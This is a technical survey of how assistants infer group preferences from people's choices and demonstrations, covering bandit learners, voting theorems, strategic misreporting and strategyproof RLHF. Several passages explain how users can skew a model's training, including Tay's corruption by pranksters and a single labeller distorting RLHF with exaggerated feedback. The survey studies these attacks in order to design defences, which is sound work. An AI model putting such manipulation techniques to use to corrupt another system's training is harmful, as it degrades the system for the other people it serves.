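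An observer who knows the learner's method can sometimes do better than the general result for no-regret learners suggests. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) assumes a learner who is optimistic about arms they have rarely tried. Such a learner quickly drops a terrible arm but keeps returning to one that is nearly as good as the best, so the observer can infer how far an arm falls short of the best from how often it is pulled. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the observer knows the exact algorithm. For a broad family of randomised learners, the observer can estimate the probability of each choice and use it to infer the learner's current reward estimates, up to an added constant.

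An assistant that maximises a sum can ignore the missing constant, but the missing information about second and third choices matters once the assistant serves more than one person.

### Why favourites are not enough for a group

Suppose the arms are three playlists, and Ann and Bea share an office, so both hear whatever is playing. The December 2020 paper by Fickinger and colleagues uses these rewards to show that the best arm for a group can be nobody's favourite.

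| | Jazz | Folk | Techno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Bea | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Ann and Bea each pick the playlist they like best, without trying to influence the assistant. Ann therefore always plays jazz, Bea always plays techno, and nobody ever plays folk. An assistant that lets them choose, or that settles on jazz or techno, has a regret of 0.1 per round forever.

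With one perfect chooser, a single pull reveals the best arm. The July paper states two theorems about an assistant that watches for a while and then commits to an arm. As people's choices become perfect, regret falls to zero with one human, but for some groups it grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The assistant can't tell from Ann's and Bea's choices whether folk is a good compromise, because they would make the same choices if Ann cared only about jazz and Bea only about techno, with rewards of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Playing folk would then add 0.5 to regret each round. If the assistant plays folk a fraction q of the time, its regret averages 0.1(1 − q) a round with the original rewards and 0.5q with the others. It can keep both averages to 1/12 at best, by playing folk one time in six. With any rule that learns only people's favourites, regret therefore grows in proportion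 to time in at least one of the two cases.

### Learning from people's mistakes

The assistant can do much better if Ann and Bea sometimes choose a playlist that isn't their favourite. Suppose each picks an arm with probability proportional to exp(βR), and the assistant knows β is 5. Ann then plays jazz about 71 per cent of the time, folk 26 per cent and techno 4 per cent. Bea's percentages are the same in reverse order.

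The logarithm of the ratio between two of these frequencies is β times the difference in reward. For jazz and folk, ln(0.705/0.259) is 1, and dividing by 5 gives a difference of 0.2. For folk and techno, the logarithm is 2 and the difference is 0.4. Since Ann's rewards add up to 1, they must be 0.6, 0.4 and 0. In general, if p(a) is the frequency of arm a,

R(a) = 1/M + (ln p(a) − average of ln p over all arms)/β.

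Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same formula for their noisy learner. Once the assistant has both people's rewards, it averages them and plays folk.

The method needs a fair amount of data because it relies on the rarest choices. Roughly 150 picks from each person would bring folk's estimated lead over jazz to twice its standard error. Those 300 rounds add about 22 in regret, after which the assistant can avoid further regret. If β were 20, Ann would play folk less than 2 per cent of the time and techno about once in 166,000 picks, so the assistant would again know little more than her favourite.

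### When the assistant misjudges the noise

If Ann and Bea have the same β but the assistant assumes the wrong value for it, all the estimated differences grow or shrink by the same factor. Folk still comes out best, but the assistant misjudges by how much.

A wrong β for just one person can change which arm the assistant chooses. Suppose Bea's β is 2 but the assistant assumes 5 for both people. Bea plays techno 51 per cent of the time, folk 34 per cent and jazz 15 per cent. The formula turns these figures into rewards of 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, which make her preferences seem weaker than they are. Jazz now has the highest estimated average, 0.40 against 0.38 for folk, so the assistant plays it for ever and loses 0.1 of average reward a round. More data makes the assistant more confident in this choice and doesn't correct the error.

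With these rewards, the assistant wrongly picks Ann's favourite if Bea's β is below 2.5 and Bea's favourite if it is above 10.

The requirement that rewards add up to 1 doesn't help to find β, because the formula meets it for every β. The requirement that no reward be negative does set a minimum for β. If Bea's β were 12, the assistant would estimate jazz to be worth −0.47 to her and could tell that it had assumed too low a β. If Bea is more careless than the assistant assumes, no estimate turns negative to reveal the error. If the modeller knew that each person found some playlist completely worthless, each person's minimum would be their actual β, but this is a strong assumption.

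People can also change how careful they are. If Ann realises that the assistant treats consistency as a sign of strong feeling, she can play only jazz. She loses nothing by doing this, since she also hears more of her favourite music during the learning phase. An assistant that relies on honest mistakes may therefore lose its evidence as soon as people start choosing more carefully.

Asking people to compare arms directly avoids some of these problems but not the dependence on noise. In Ahmed and Ghasemi's *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), a decision-maker chooses two arms in each round, and every user reports which one she prefers. The reports are noisy but not strategic. An arm's score for a user is twice the probability that she prefers it to her favourite, and the decision-maker maximises the product of the users' expected scores.

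To measure one user's scores, the learner has to keep playing her favourite arm, which everyone else may dislike. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that regret must therefore grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) over T rounds, while with a single user it can grow as slowly as log T. Their algorithms match the T^(2/3) rate apart from logarithmic factors, so average regret per round still falls to zero as T grows.

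But the target differs from average reward. If Ann and Bea make comparisons with a β of 5, folk scores 0.54 for each of them, and each person's least favourite playlist scores 0.09 for them. The product of expected scores is 0.29 for folk and 0.30 for a coin toss between jazz and techno. The decision-maker would choose the coin toss, even though folk would give each of them a reward of 0.4 and the coin toss an expected reward of only 0.3.

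### Getting a full ranking from each person

If people choose perfectly, the assistant can still learn more than their favourites by making them move on to other arms. In December, Fickinger and colleagues proposed a mechanism that does this:

1. In each of M passes, every human takes a turn to pick an arm.
2. If she hasn't picked that arm before, the assistant gives her its reward and adds 1/t to the arm's score, where t is the number of the pass. If she has, she gets nothing and the score stays the same.
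3. After each pass, the assistant stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M) and chooses an arm uniformly at random.
4. If it completes all M passes, it draws an arm with probability proportional to its score.

If Ann picks jazz first, folk second and techno third, she has revealed her whole ranking, and the playlists get 1, 1/2 and 1/3 of a point from her.

The assistant gets through all M passes without stopping with probability (2^(−1/M))^M, or one half. It therefore chooses uniformly half the time and by score the other half. This is the harmonic rule, a voting rule that Boutilier and colleagues published in 2015 and that *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) describes. The July paper gives the stopping probability as 2^(−1/M), which must be a mistake. With that value and three arms, the assistant would stop after each pass with a probability of 79 per cent instead of 21, and would reach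 the score lottery less than 1 per cent of the time.

### How good the lottery is

Fickinger and colleagues measure the mechanism by its *welfare ratio*, the best possible welfare divided by the mechanism's expected welfare, for the worst possible set of rewards. They put the ratio at O(√(M log M)), which means that it grows no faster than a constant times √(M log M). Given honest rankings, the bound follows from four steps:

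- If Ann ranks an arm in place k, at least k − 1 others are worth as much to her. Her rewards add up to 1, so this arm is worth at most 1/k, which is the number of points she gives it.
- The best arm's score is therefore at least Nw*. Everyone's points add up to N·H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M. The score lottery picks the best arm with probability at least w*/H, for an expected welfare of at least w*²/H.
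- A uniform choice has an expected welfare of exactly 1/M.
- Each method applies half the time, so expected welfare is at least half of w*²/H + 1/M. Whatever w* is, dividing w* by this amount gives at most √(M·H), and H grows like log M.

The limit √(M·H) is about 2.3 for three arms and 23 for a hundred. With a hundred arms, choosing uniformly at random alone could have a ratio of 100.

No rule that uses only rankings can do much better, since Boutilier and colleagues proved that the ratio must grow at least as fast as √M. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) gives a randomized rule that achieves this rate. Without randomness, the best ratio is on the order of M² (*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, 2025), because an arm can win when a small group ranks it first, even if its supporters barely prefer it and it is worth nothing to everyone else.

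These guarantees cover the worst case, and the mechanism can perform poorly in ordinary cases. In the office, jazz and techno each score 4/3 and folk scores 1. The assistant chooses folk only 30 per cent of the time, and its expected welfare is 0.330. Choosing a playlist at random would give 0.333. The rankings don't show how close folk comes to each person's favourite, so learning them in full doesn't help here.

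### Why people would rank honestly

The payments influence the order of Ann's picks through discounting. If she counted all passes equally and was sure to complete them, her payments would add up to 1 in any order. With a discount factor of 0.9 per pass, picking jazz before folk is worth 0.96 to her and the reverse order 0.94, so she picks her favourites first. The chance that the assistant will stop early has a similar effect, because she may never reach the later passes.

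She has no reason to change the order because of the final lottery. Each point she gives an arm raises its chances by the same amount, so she does best by giving the most points to the arm she likes most, whatever Bea does.

But this assumes that she eventually picks every arm, which the algorithm as printed doesn't ensure. In the last pass, Ann can pick jazz again instead of techno. She loses nothing, because techno is worth nothing to her, and techno gets a third of a point less. If the score lottery takes place, her expected reward from it rises from 0.327 to 0.36. The assistant could prevent this by automatically giving any points she withholds to the arms she hasn't picked.

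The mechanism also needs a planner that will stick to it. Suppose there are a hundred arms and everyone values the same one at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone picks it in the first pass, and the assistant still chooses another arm about 90 per cent of the time. A strategic assistant would choose the unanimous favourite at once. But if people expected the assistant to pick whichever arm looked best from their rankings, they could have reason to rank strategically when they disagreed. The assistant also has to refuse to play jazz for Ann the second time she asks, even though playing it would please her and have no downside.

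### Bandits with strategic participants

Several papers from 2026 study bandits with self-interested participants. The papers usually address *free-riding*. Everyone faces the same arms with the same unknown rewards, and each participant would like the others to try the doubtful ones.

In *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026) keep a group collaborating without payments by controlling who receives information. In each round, members show which arms they pulled, and then those who followed the plan tell each other what rewards they received. Anyone who didn't follow it has to continue alone. A member may also leave whenever she expects to do no better in the group than alone. Following this protocol is a Nash equilibrium, and with a standard algorithm each member's regret falls roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

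The plan has to divide the exploration fairly among the members. If one member has to do most of it, she leaves, then the next member leaves, and eventually everyone works alone.

*Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses monetary penalties instead. A central principal sees only the agents' reported estimates, not their pulls or rewards. It compares each agent's report with an estimate from everyone else's data and charges a penalty that grows very steeply with the discrepancy. The expected penalty is finite for honest agents and infinite for those who explore too little. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, and each agent's regret is lower by a factor of the square root of the number of agents than if it learned alone.

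| | What people have in common | Who sees the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fickinger and colleagues | the arm that someone pulls, but not their tastes | each human knows her own in advance, and the assistant sees none |
| Barnea and colleagues | the value of every arm | each agent sees her own and can prove what they were |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | the value of every arm | each agent sees her own and reports an estimate |

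These guarantees don't carry over to Ann and Bea. The threat of exclusion works because other people's results are useful, but Ann already knows what she likes and learns nothing about her own taste from Bea's enjoyment of techno. The penalty test assumes that honest reports differ only by chance, so it would treat Ann's and Bea's difference in taste as cheating and fine them both. Like the inference from Ann's and Bea's mistakes, it is also sensitive to a wrong assumption about noise. In simulations, it tolerated rewards 20 per cent noisier than expected, but at 50 per cent honest agents began to incur large penalties too.

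Other work changes who makes the decisions. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, study a platform that recommends arms to a stream of users, each of whom would rather take the best-looking arm than help the platform explore. They show that users follow the recommendations in an approximate equilibrium if the platform would have gained little by consistently replacing one recommendation with another. The platform needn't know the users' beliefs, which may conflict, but users must be unsure of their position in the sequence. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) studies self-interested agents who see all the earlier arms and rewards and choose for themselves, with no platform to advise them. The assistant in the collective bandit can pull arms itself, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to explore, but it does have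 to find out what people want, which neither paper addresses.

The learner in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) sees other agents' actions but not their rewards, much like Fickinger and colleagues' assistant. Those agents may have irrelevant aims or even be misleading. Unlike that assistant, the learner also gets its own rewards, so it can check whose choices are worth copying.

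The guarantees about free-riding would be more relevant to colleagues who have the same tastes but don't yet know which playlist they like, as in a group version of Chan and colleagues' game. Each would benefit from the others' experience, so each might leave the others to try unfamiliar albums. But Barnea and colleagues' protocol requires people to prove what reward they got, which is easier for a measured result than for how much someone enjoyed a song.

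## Detecting and reducing distorted demonstrations

An assistant that infers rewards from people's choices can infer the wrong ones if people choose in order to influence it. Ann did this in the two-person paperclip game when she made staples she didn't want so that the assistant would make the mixed batch. Ideally, the assistant would follow a rule under which nobody gains from doing this, but a theorem from voting theory shows that few such rules exist.

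### Gibbard's theorem applied to demonstrations

A rule is *straightforward* if every person, whatever her rewards, has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, studied rules that turn people's strategies into a lottery over outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues point out that an assistant learning from demonstrations is such a rule. The demonstrations are the strategies, and the assistant's trajectory is the outcome. If people care only about what the assistant does, so that κ is zero, every straightforward rule is a random mixture of rules of these kinds:

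- *unilateral* rules, where one person picks from a fixed menu of lotteries and nobody else has any influence
- *duple* rules, where only two outcomes are possible

The theorem covers *versatile* demonstrations, meaning those that are dominant for a whole region of possible rewards and not just for borderline cases.

In the office with three playlists, a unilateral rule might let Ann choose alone, and a duple rule might hold a vote between jazz and techno. Fickinger and colleagues consider none of the straightforward rules acceptable. A unilateral rule ignores all but one person, and a duple rule excludes options, in this case folk, before anyone has expressed a preference.

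Mixtures are less objectionable than this suggests. Under *random dictatorship*, the assistant picks a person at random and does what she likes best, which at least treats everyone alike. But the assistant never plays folk, so Ann and Bea expect an average reward of 0.3 instead of 0.4. The lottery mechanism from the bandit game is also a mixture, because drawing an arm by score amounts to picking a person at random and then drawing from her ranking. It sometimes plays folk, but it can also play something that everybody ranks last. For rules based on rankings, Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) that only mixtures of dictatorships are both strategy-proof and certain to give a Pareto-optimal outcome.

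The theorem assumes that people's rewards could be anything. It doesn't apply to the median rule for the office lights because each person has a single ideal brightness and likes other settings less the further they are from it. Payments between people and the system are another way to avoid the theorem. Fickinger and colleagues used neither approach, since rewards in real tasks can have several peaks and their model has no money. A rule might still be safe in practice if exploiting it required too much computation, so they tested whether a common learning method was protected in this way.

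### Exaggerating to an assistant that matches average features

The method pools all the demonstrations and treats them as the work of one noisily optimal person. Let φ(τ) be the total of each feature along a trajectory τ, such as the time spent near a window. The assistant assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(ω·φ(τ)) and looks for the weights ω that make the N demonstrations most likely. The logarithm of their likelihood is

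Σ ω·φ(τᵢ) − N log Z(ω),

where Z(ω) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The slope of log Z is the expected feature total under ω, so the likelihood is highest when

E_ω[φ] = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N))/N.

The assistant therefore ends up with weights whose expected features match the average demonstration. If fᵢ is the feature total that person i's own best policy would produce, she wants this average to equal fᵢ. Solving for her own demonstration gives

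φ(τᵢ) = N fᵢ − Σ φ(τⱼ), summed over the other people j.

In other words, she starts from the others' average and adds N times the shift she wants in the group's average. This is why Ann asked for a brightness of 0.9 when she wanted 0.7 and expected Bea to ask for 0.5. In a group of ten whose other members averaged 0.5, she would need to ask for 2.5, which is off the scale, so she would ask for 1.

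If Bea does the same, they can't both succeed. Suppose Ann wants 0.7 and Bea wants 0.4, and each keeps adjusting her request to the other's. Ann ends up requesting 1 and Bea 0. The assistant sets the lights to 0.5, which is worse for the two of them together than the 0.55 that honest requests would have produced.

Standard solvers can find the best demonstration in polynomial time, even though the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. This is possible because the expected features depend only on the probability that she is in each state and takes each action at each step. These probabilities, called an *occupancy measure*, must satisfy linear equations. At the start they must match the initial distribution, and at each later step the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of having moved there. The squared distance between the expected features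 and her target is a convex quadratic function of these probabilities, so finding the best demonstration is a convex quadratic program. On a grid with 30 squares, 40 steps and four possible moves, the solver chooses 4,800 probabilities, whereas there are about 10²⁴ sequences of moves.

This shows that computation is no barrier to an attacker, though the method falls slightly short of an exact best response. The solution can be a random mix of paths, and a single path drawn from it hits the target only on average. If the target is out of reach, the nearest achievable feature total may not be the one the attacker likes best, because squared distance counts all features equally, whereas the attacker values some more than others. Fickinger and colleagues call the solver a heuristic in their July paper. The attacker also has to know or guess what the others will demonstrate.

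The test used a 5 × 6 grid with three features and 40 steps. The attacker's weights were (0.9, 1, 0), so she valued the first two features about equally and didn't care about the third. When the other person's weights were (1, 0, 0), an honest demonstration was optimal for her, probably because the other person's demonstration moved the assistant towards the first feature, which she liked almost as much as the second. When the other person's weights were (0, 0, 1), the solver found a dishonest path that served her better.

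In December, Fickinger and colleagues varied κ, how much the attacker cared about her own demonstration, while the other person stayed honest. Above a κ of about 100, honesty became her best choice, and the welfare produced by the assistant rose significantly. That threshold is specific to this experiment. The solver's objective weighs κ times her direct reward against a squared distance between features, so this κ isn't on the same scale as the κ that weighs her own reward against the assistant's.

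### Tay

Fickinger and colleagues use Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that pranksters corrupted, as a real example of this problem. They identify three faults. Tay learned from people who knew they could manipulate it, when it could have learned from ordinary conversations. Its creators wanted it to imitate a normal person, while its users wanted entertainment. The users also disagreed among themselves, and those who wanted offensive jokes shifted its behavior away from what others would have liked. The pranksters sent messages that were extreme, and they sent a very large number of them.

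The feature-matching formula accounts for both exaggerating and flooding the system with demonstrations. To move the average by a given amount, someone who supplies a share s of the data has to shift her own demonstrations 1/s times as far. That means ten times as far if she supplies a tenth of the data, but only twice as far if she supplies half. She can therefore supply more data instead of exaggerating as much. Fickinger and colleagues' model rules out flooding by assuming that each person can give only one demonstration.

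They also claim that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had read people's work accounts, because profanity has worse consequences for people there. This seems likely for racist jokes, but it isn't quite the remedy their theory describes. Fear of an employer discourages certain messages whether or not they are sincere. An assistant trained on work accounts would learn how people behave in front of their managers, which is another kind of distortion.

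### Demonstrations that matter to the demonstrator

Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from actions whose results people care about. A person who gives a dishonest demonstration then directly reduces her own reward, and the loss grows with κ. They call a mechanism *collegial* if people get enough of their reward through their own work to make honesty worthwhile.

They state that if rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, every mechanism is straightforward once κ exceeds M. For other rewards, they replace this threshold with M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between any principal's highest reward and her next highest. The idea is that a principal who demonstrates dishonestly loses at least κ (or κγ) directly and can gain at most M from the assistant.

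Neither bound is quite right as stated. Suppose three people choose among options A, B and C by *plurality*, in which the option with the most picks wins and the assistant breaks ties at random. Ann values A and B at 1 and C at 0. If the others pick A and C, Ann should pick A, which then wins. Picking B would cause a three-way tie, with a one-in-three chance of C. If the others pick B and C, she should pick B for the same reason. Both picks give her the same direct reward, so κ has no effect on the comparison. She has no dominant strategy however large κ is, so the mechanism isn't straightforward. Her best response is still always an optimal demonstration, one that gives her the highest direct reward available. The assistant can therefore trust that she has picked one of her favourites, but which one she picks may depend on what the others do.

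The bounds also leave out the length of the task. M limits the reward at each step, so over T steps a lie can gain her as much as T × M. Suppose M = 1, κ = 2 and T = 40. A lie that lowers her direct reward by 1 loses her 2 after weighting by κ, but it could gain her 40 if it raised her reward from the assistant's actions from 0 to 1 at every step. With whole-number rewards, κ must therefore exceed T × M. With other rewards, it must exceed T × M divided by the smallest gap in total reward between her best demonstration and any worse one. This gap can be smaller than γ, because the best available path may not include the state she likes most.

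The κ needed to deter a lie grows without limit as a person's preference approaches indifference. In the two-person paperclip game, suppose Ann knows that Bea will make two paperclips. Ann then gains by making staples if her θ is between 0.5 and (50 + 2κ)/(90 + 4κ). If θ is uniform, a share 5/(90 + 4κ) of people fall in this range, which is 5.3 per cent when κ is 1, 2 per cent when it is 40 and 1 per cent when it is 100. These people barely prefer paperclips, so they lose little by making staples, but Bea can still lose 31 points.

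These values of κ are also hard to reach in practice. At a κ of 40, Ann values her own two items as much as 80 of the assistant's, and the assistant makes only 90 or 100. For someone with her θ of 0.52, honesty is therefore worthwhile only when her own work matters to her about as much as the assistant's, but people usually want an assistant because it will do most of the work.

In the July paper by Fickinger and colleagues, repetition has a similar effect. Each person picks an arm T times, then the assistant pulls one arm once. Suppose a person's best arm is worth R* and her next best is worth Δ less. If she picks a worse arm in more than a fraction 1 − g of her turns, she loses more than (1 − g)TΔ, while the assistant's single pull can gain her at most R*. So if T is greater than R*/((1 − g)Δ), she does better to be truthful.

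Suppose the assistant counts each person's most frequent pick as her vote. To change her vote, she must pick something else at least half the time, so g is one half. Ann values the playlists at 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Seven picks are enough to keep her vote honest, because changing it would take at least four picks of folk or techno and lose her at least 0.8. This assumes that the others don't change their picks in response to hers and that the assistant acts once. If it instead played the winning playlist a thousand times, Ann would need more than six thousand picks of her own for the same guarantee.

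### Three voters and three options

Even when κ is too low to guarantee honesty, it reduces the number of people who have a reason to lie. Fickinger and colleagues measure this effect for three people who choose among three options by plurality vote. In their setup, each person's rewards add up to 1 and are *manipulable* if her best pick depends on what the others pick.

Let a, b and c be a person's rewards for A, B and C, with a ≥ b ≥ c. If the other two agree, her pick can't change the result. If one of them picks A, she makes A win by picking it too. Only when the others pick B and C might she want to abandon A, because an honest pick then leads to a three-way tie worth (a + b + c)/3 = 1/3. Picking B makes B win. Including her direct reward, she prefers B if

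(1 + κ)b > 1/3 + κa.

Someone with rewards of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is manipulable when κ is 0 but not when it is 1. Her payoffs when the others pick B and C are:

| She picks | κ = 0 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.200 |

For her the change comes at a κ of 2/3.

The rewards with a ≥ b ≥ c form a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the manipulable share of these rewards is a share of the triangle's area. The line on which she is indifferent always passes through the last corner, where all the options are worth the same, so it divides the area in the same proportion as it divides the opposite side, where c is 0 and b runs from 0 to 1/2. When κ is 0, the line meets that side at b = 1/3, so the last third is manipulable. When κ is 1, it meets the side at b = 4/9, which leaves a ninth. The other orderings of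 the options are symmetrical, so the manipulable share of all possible rewards falls from 1/3 to 1/9, as Fickinger and colleagues found. For any κ, the share is 1/(3(1 + 2κ)), which is about 1.6 per cent when κ is 10 and never reaches zero.

The July paper gives 1/9 as the share of rewards that are manipulable when people announce their choices but not when they demonstrate them. But by this calculation that share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9, and 1/9 is the share that remains manipulable by demonstration.

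Each share is the chance that one person's reward is manipulable if all possible rewards are equally likely. If the three people's rewards are independent, the chance that at least one is manipulable falls from about 70 per cent to about 30 per cent. A person with a manipulable reward won't necessarily lie. Lying helps her only when one of the others picks her second choice and the other picks her third, which happens two times in nine if their favourites are random, and she has to predict this.

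### Whether people adjust their behaviour

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the 657 who remained after exclusions. The experiment varied only the instructions. Each participant listened to two five-minute sessions of randomly chosen songs, so nothing a participant did could affect the songs in those sessions.

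Some participants read that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The rest read that it would learn what people in general like. Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs on average, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and clicked 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. The effect on likes and dislikes was about three times as large among people who used music recommendation platforms more than once a week, who presumably had more to gain from good recommendations.

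Before the second session, the researchers also told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. The second group also gave fewer ratings than people who were told neither, although its instructions didn't mention ratings. This makes it less likely that participants were only doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

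In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described adjusting their behaviour on real platforms. This figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the free-text answers in ten separate sessions and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Some answers described plain misreporting. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want too many similar ones.

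The experiment gives good evidence that people respond to what they believe about an algorithm, but weaker evidence that they lie to it. Someone who rates more songs may just be giving more honest information. The participants were also trying to improve their own recommendations, so most of their behaviour is closer to teaching in the one-human game than to Ann's distortion. The stakes were low, and because the study measured average effects, it can't show how many individuals changed their behaviour.

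Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) surveyed 100 users for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* and found that 32 had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. Many such campaigns aim to help creators whose work users believe the algorithm suppresses, and in the paper's model they can succeed. The model's recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in people's ratings, so it can discard a small group's tastes. If enough mainstream users overrate an item that the small group likes, the group's pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep. The small group then gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones, provided the mainstream users don't overrate the item so much that the system starts recommending content to them as if they belonged to the small group.

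Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a website where readers record the books they read. They trained a small language model to recommend books, then changed the records of 80 per cent of the mainstream readers to show books by ten niche authors. Recommendations to the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The mainstream readers' false records weren't distorted in Ann's sense, because they served other people's interests. An assistant that discarded every insincere demonstration would have made the outcome worse.

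People also misreport when they have nothing to gain. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that subjects in earlier laboratory experiments sometimes hid their true preferences even under strategy-proof rules, and suggests that the benefit of such rules depends on whether people understand them. A strategy-proof rule may therefore produce less accurate reports than the theory predicts if its users don't trust it.

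### Labellers who train language models

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which labellers compare pairs of answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that labellers become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their judgements. It cites work showing that the usual method implicitly follows the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how many other options voters rank below it. A labeller who likes answer A best and fears that B will win can falsely claim to prefer C to B, which lowers B's score and leaves A's unchanged.

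Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one strategic labeller can ruin the result of methods built for people with different preferences. They assume that each labeller's rewards are a weighted sum of known features. In their worst case, the strategic labeller overstates her interest in a feature that nobody cares about.

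For example, ten labellers judge two answers, the first with one unit of feature x and the second with one unit of feature y. Nine labellers give x a weight of 1, one gives it −1, and all of them give y a weight of 0. The average weight on x is 0.8, so a system that averages the weights chooses the first answer, for a total reward of 8. If the dissenter claims a weight of 9 on y, the average weight on y becomes 0.9 and the system chooses the second answer, which is worth nothing to anyone. She gains 1 and the others lose 9 in total. As with Tay, she uses an extreme input, and it works because nobody else has a reason to contradict her about y.

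Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a strategyproof method with k labellers, which gives none of them a reason to lie, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the earlier version of Gibbard's theorem, which implies that the method must either obey one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed options. Suppose each labeller has a favourite that is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth almost 1 to everybody. Obeying one labeller then gives a total of 1 instead of almost k, even if that labeller is chosen at random.

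The worst case occurs only with many options as well as many labellers. If there are only M options and nobody's reward is negative, an assistant that picks one at random is strategyproof and achieves at least 1/M of the best welfare. With three options and a thousand labellers, this guarantees a third of the best welfare rather than a thousandth.

To avoid the trade-off, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeller's weights separately and take the median weight for each feature. They then choose the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data. With k labellers, n comparisons per labeller and d features, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. This bound also requires each labeller's comparisons to be informative about every policy the system might adopt, because a lie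 could push it towards any of them. The loss of welfare is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n). Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second, so if the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

The guarantee holds only if the system can vary every feature independently. The system then sets each feature high or low according to the sign of the median weight, and a labeller who lies about her own weight can only move the median away from her true weight. In many shared decisions, the features can't vary independently. An office that plays more jazz has to play less of something else, and in the paperclip game an assistant that makes ninety paperclips can't also make ninety staples.

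Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for rules that need no such condition. They also assume that rewards are linear in known features, and they summarise a model by its *impact*, which is how much its choices change each feature on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is then her weights multiplied by the impact. This limits the possible preferences enough to allow more straightforward rules than Gibbard's theorem does. For example, the system can hold a separate vote on every question it will face. Voting honestly is best because a vote records only which answer someone prefers, so nobody can exaggerate. Random dictatorship is a special case, and a single model that answers with the right probabilities can usually reproduce it.

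They prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons is itself strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions resemble those the model will face. This is consistent with the result about the Borda count because it applies to a model that picks between two answers with the same probabilities as the fitted preferences. Each label then shifts the model's behaviour like one vote. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer doesn't have this protection.

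Voting does not measure how strongly people feel. If 99 people slightly prefer one answer and one person would suffer badly from it, random dictatorship gives that answer 99 times in a hundred. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best possible welfare can be any number of times greater than what random dictatorship achieves. In four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best welfare, because the data contained no conflict that lopsided. On the language-model answers, however, random dictatorship, pooled training and even the policy with the highest total welfare each left some of the 2,387 participants worse off than a model that chose at random.

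Other methods reward honest labellers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims to adjust the weight of each worker's feedback over time so that truthful workers gain more influence or pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier method of this type as a search for the most accurate labeller. That makes sense when the comparisons have right answers, but not when they depend on taste, as Ann's and Bea's do for music.

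### Checks a designer can run

A single demonstration usually can't reveal distortion. When Ann makes two staples, for example, she looks exactly like someone who prefers staples. A designer can compute how far a demonstration falls short of the best one under each possible reward function. If it falls well short under all of them, no honest and careful person would have given it, though an honest but careless person might. An attacker who imitates someone with different tastes will pass this test.

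Comparing groups is more informative, and the design that Cen and colleagues used is easy to adapt. A designer could randomly assign people to three versions of the same task. The first group is told that no assistant will use their actions, the second that an assistant will study each person in order to help only that person, and the third that the assistant will also help that person's colleagues. A difference between the first two groups suggests teaching. A further change in the third group suggests distortion, though some of it may come from people who stop teaching because they leave it to others.

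The comparison should cover the spread of people's behaviour as well as the average. In the office with the shared lights, if everyone exaggerates as Ann did, the average request stays at 1/2 but the variance doubles from 1/12 to 1/6.

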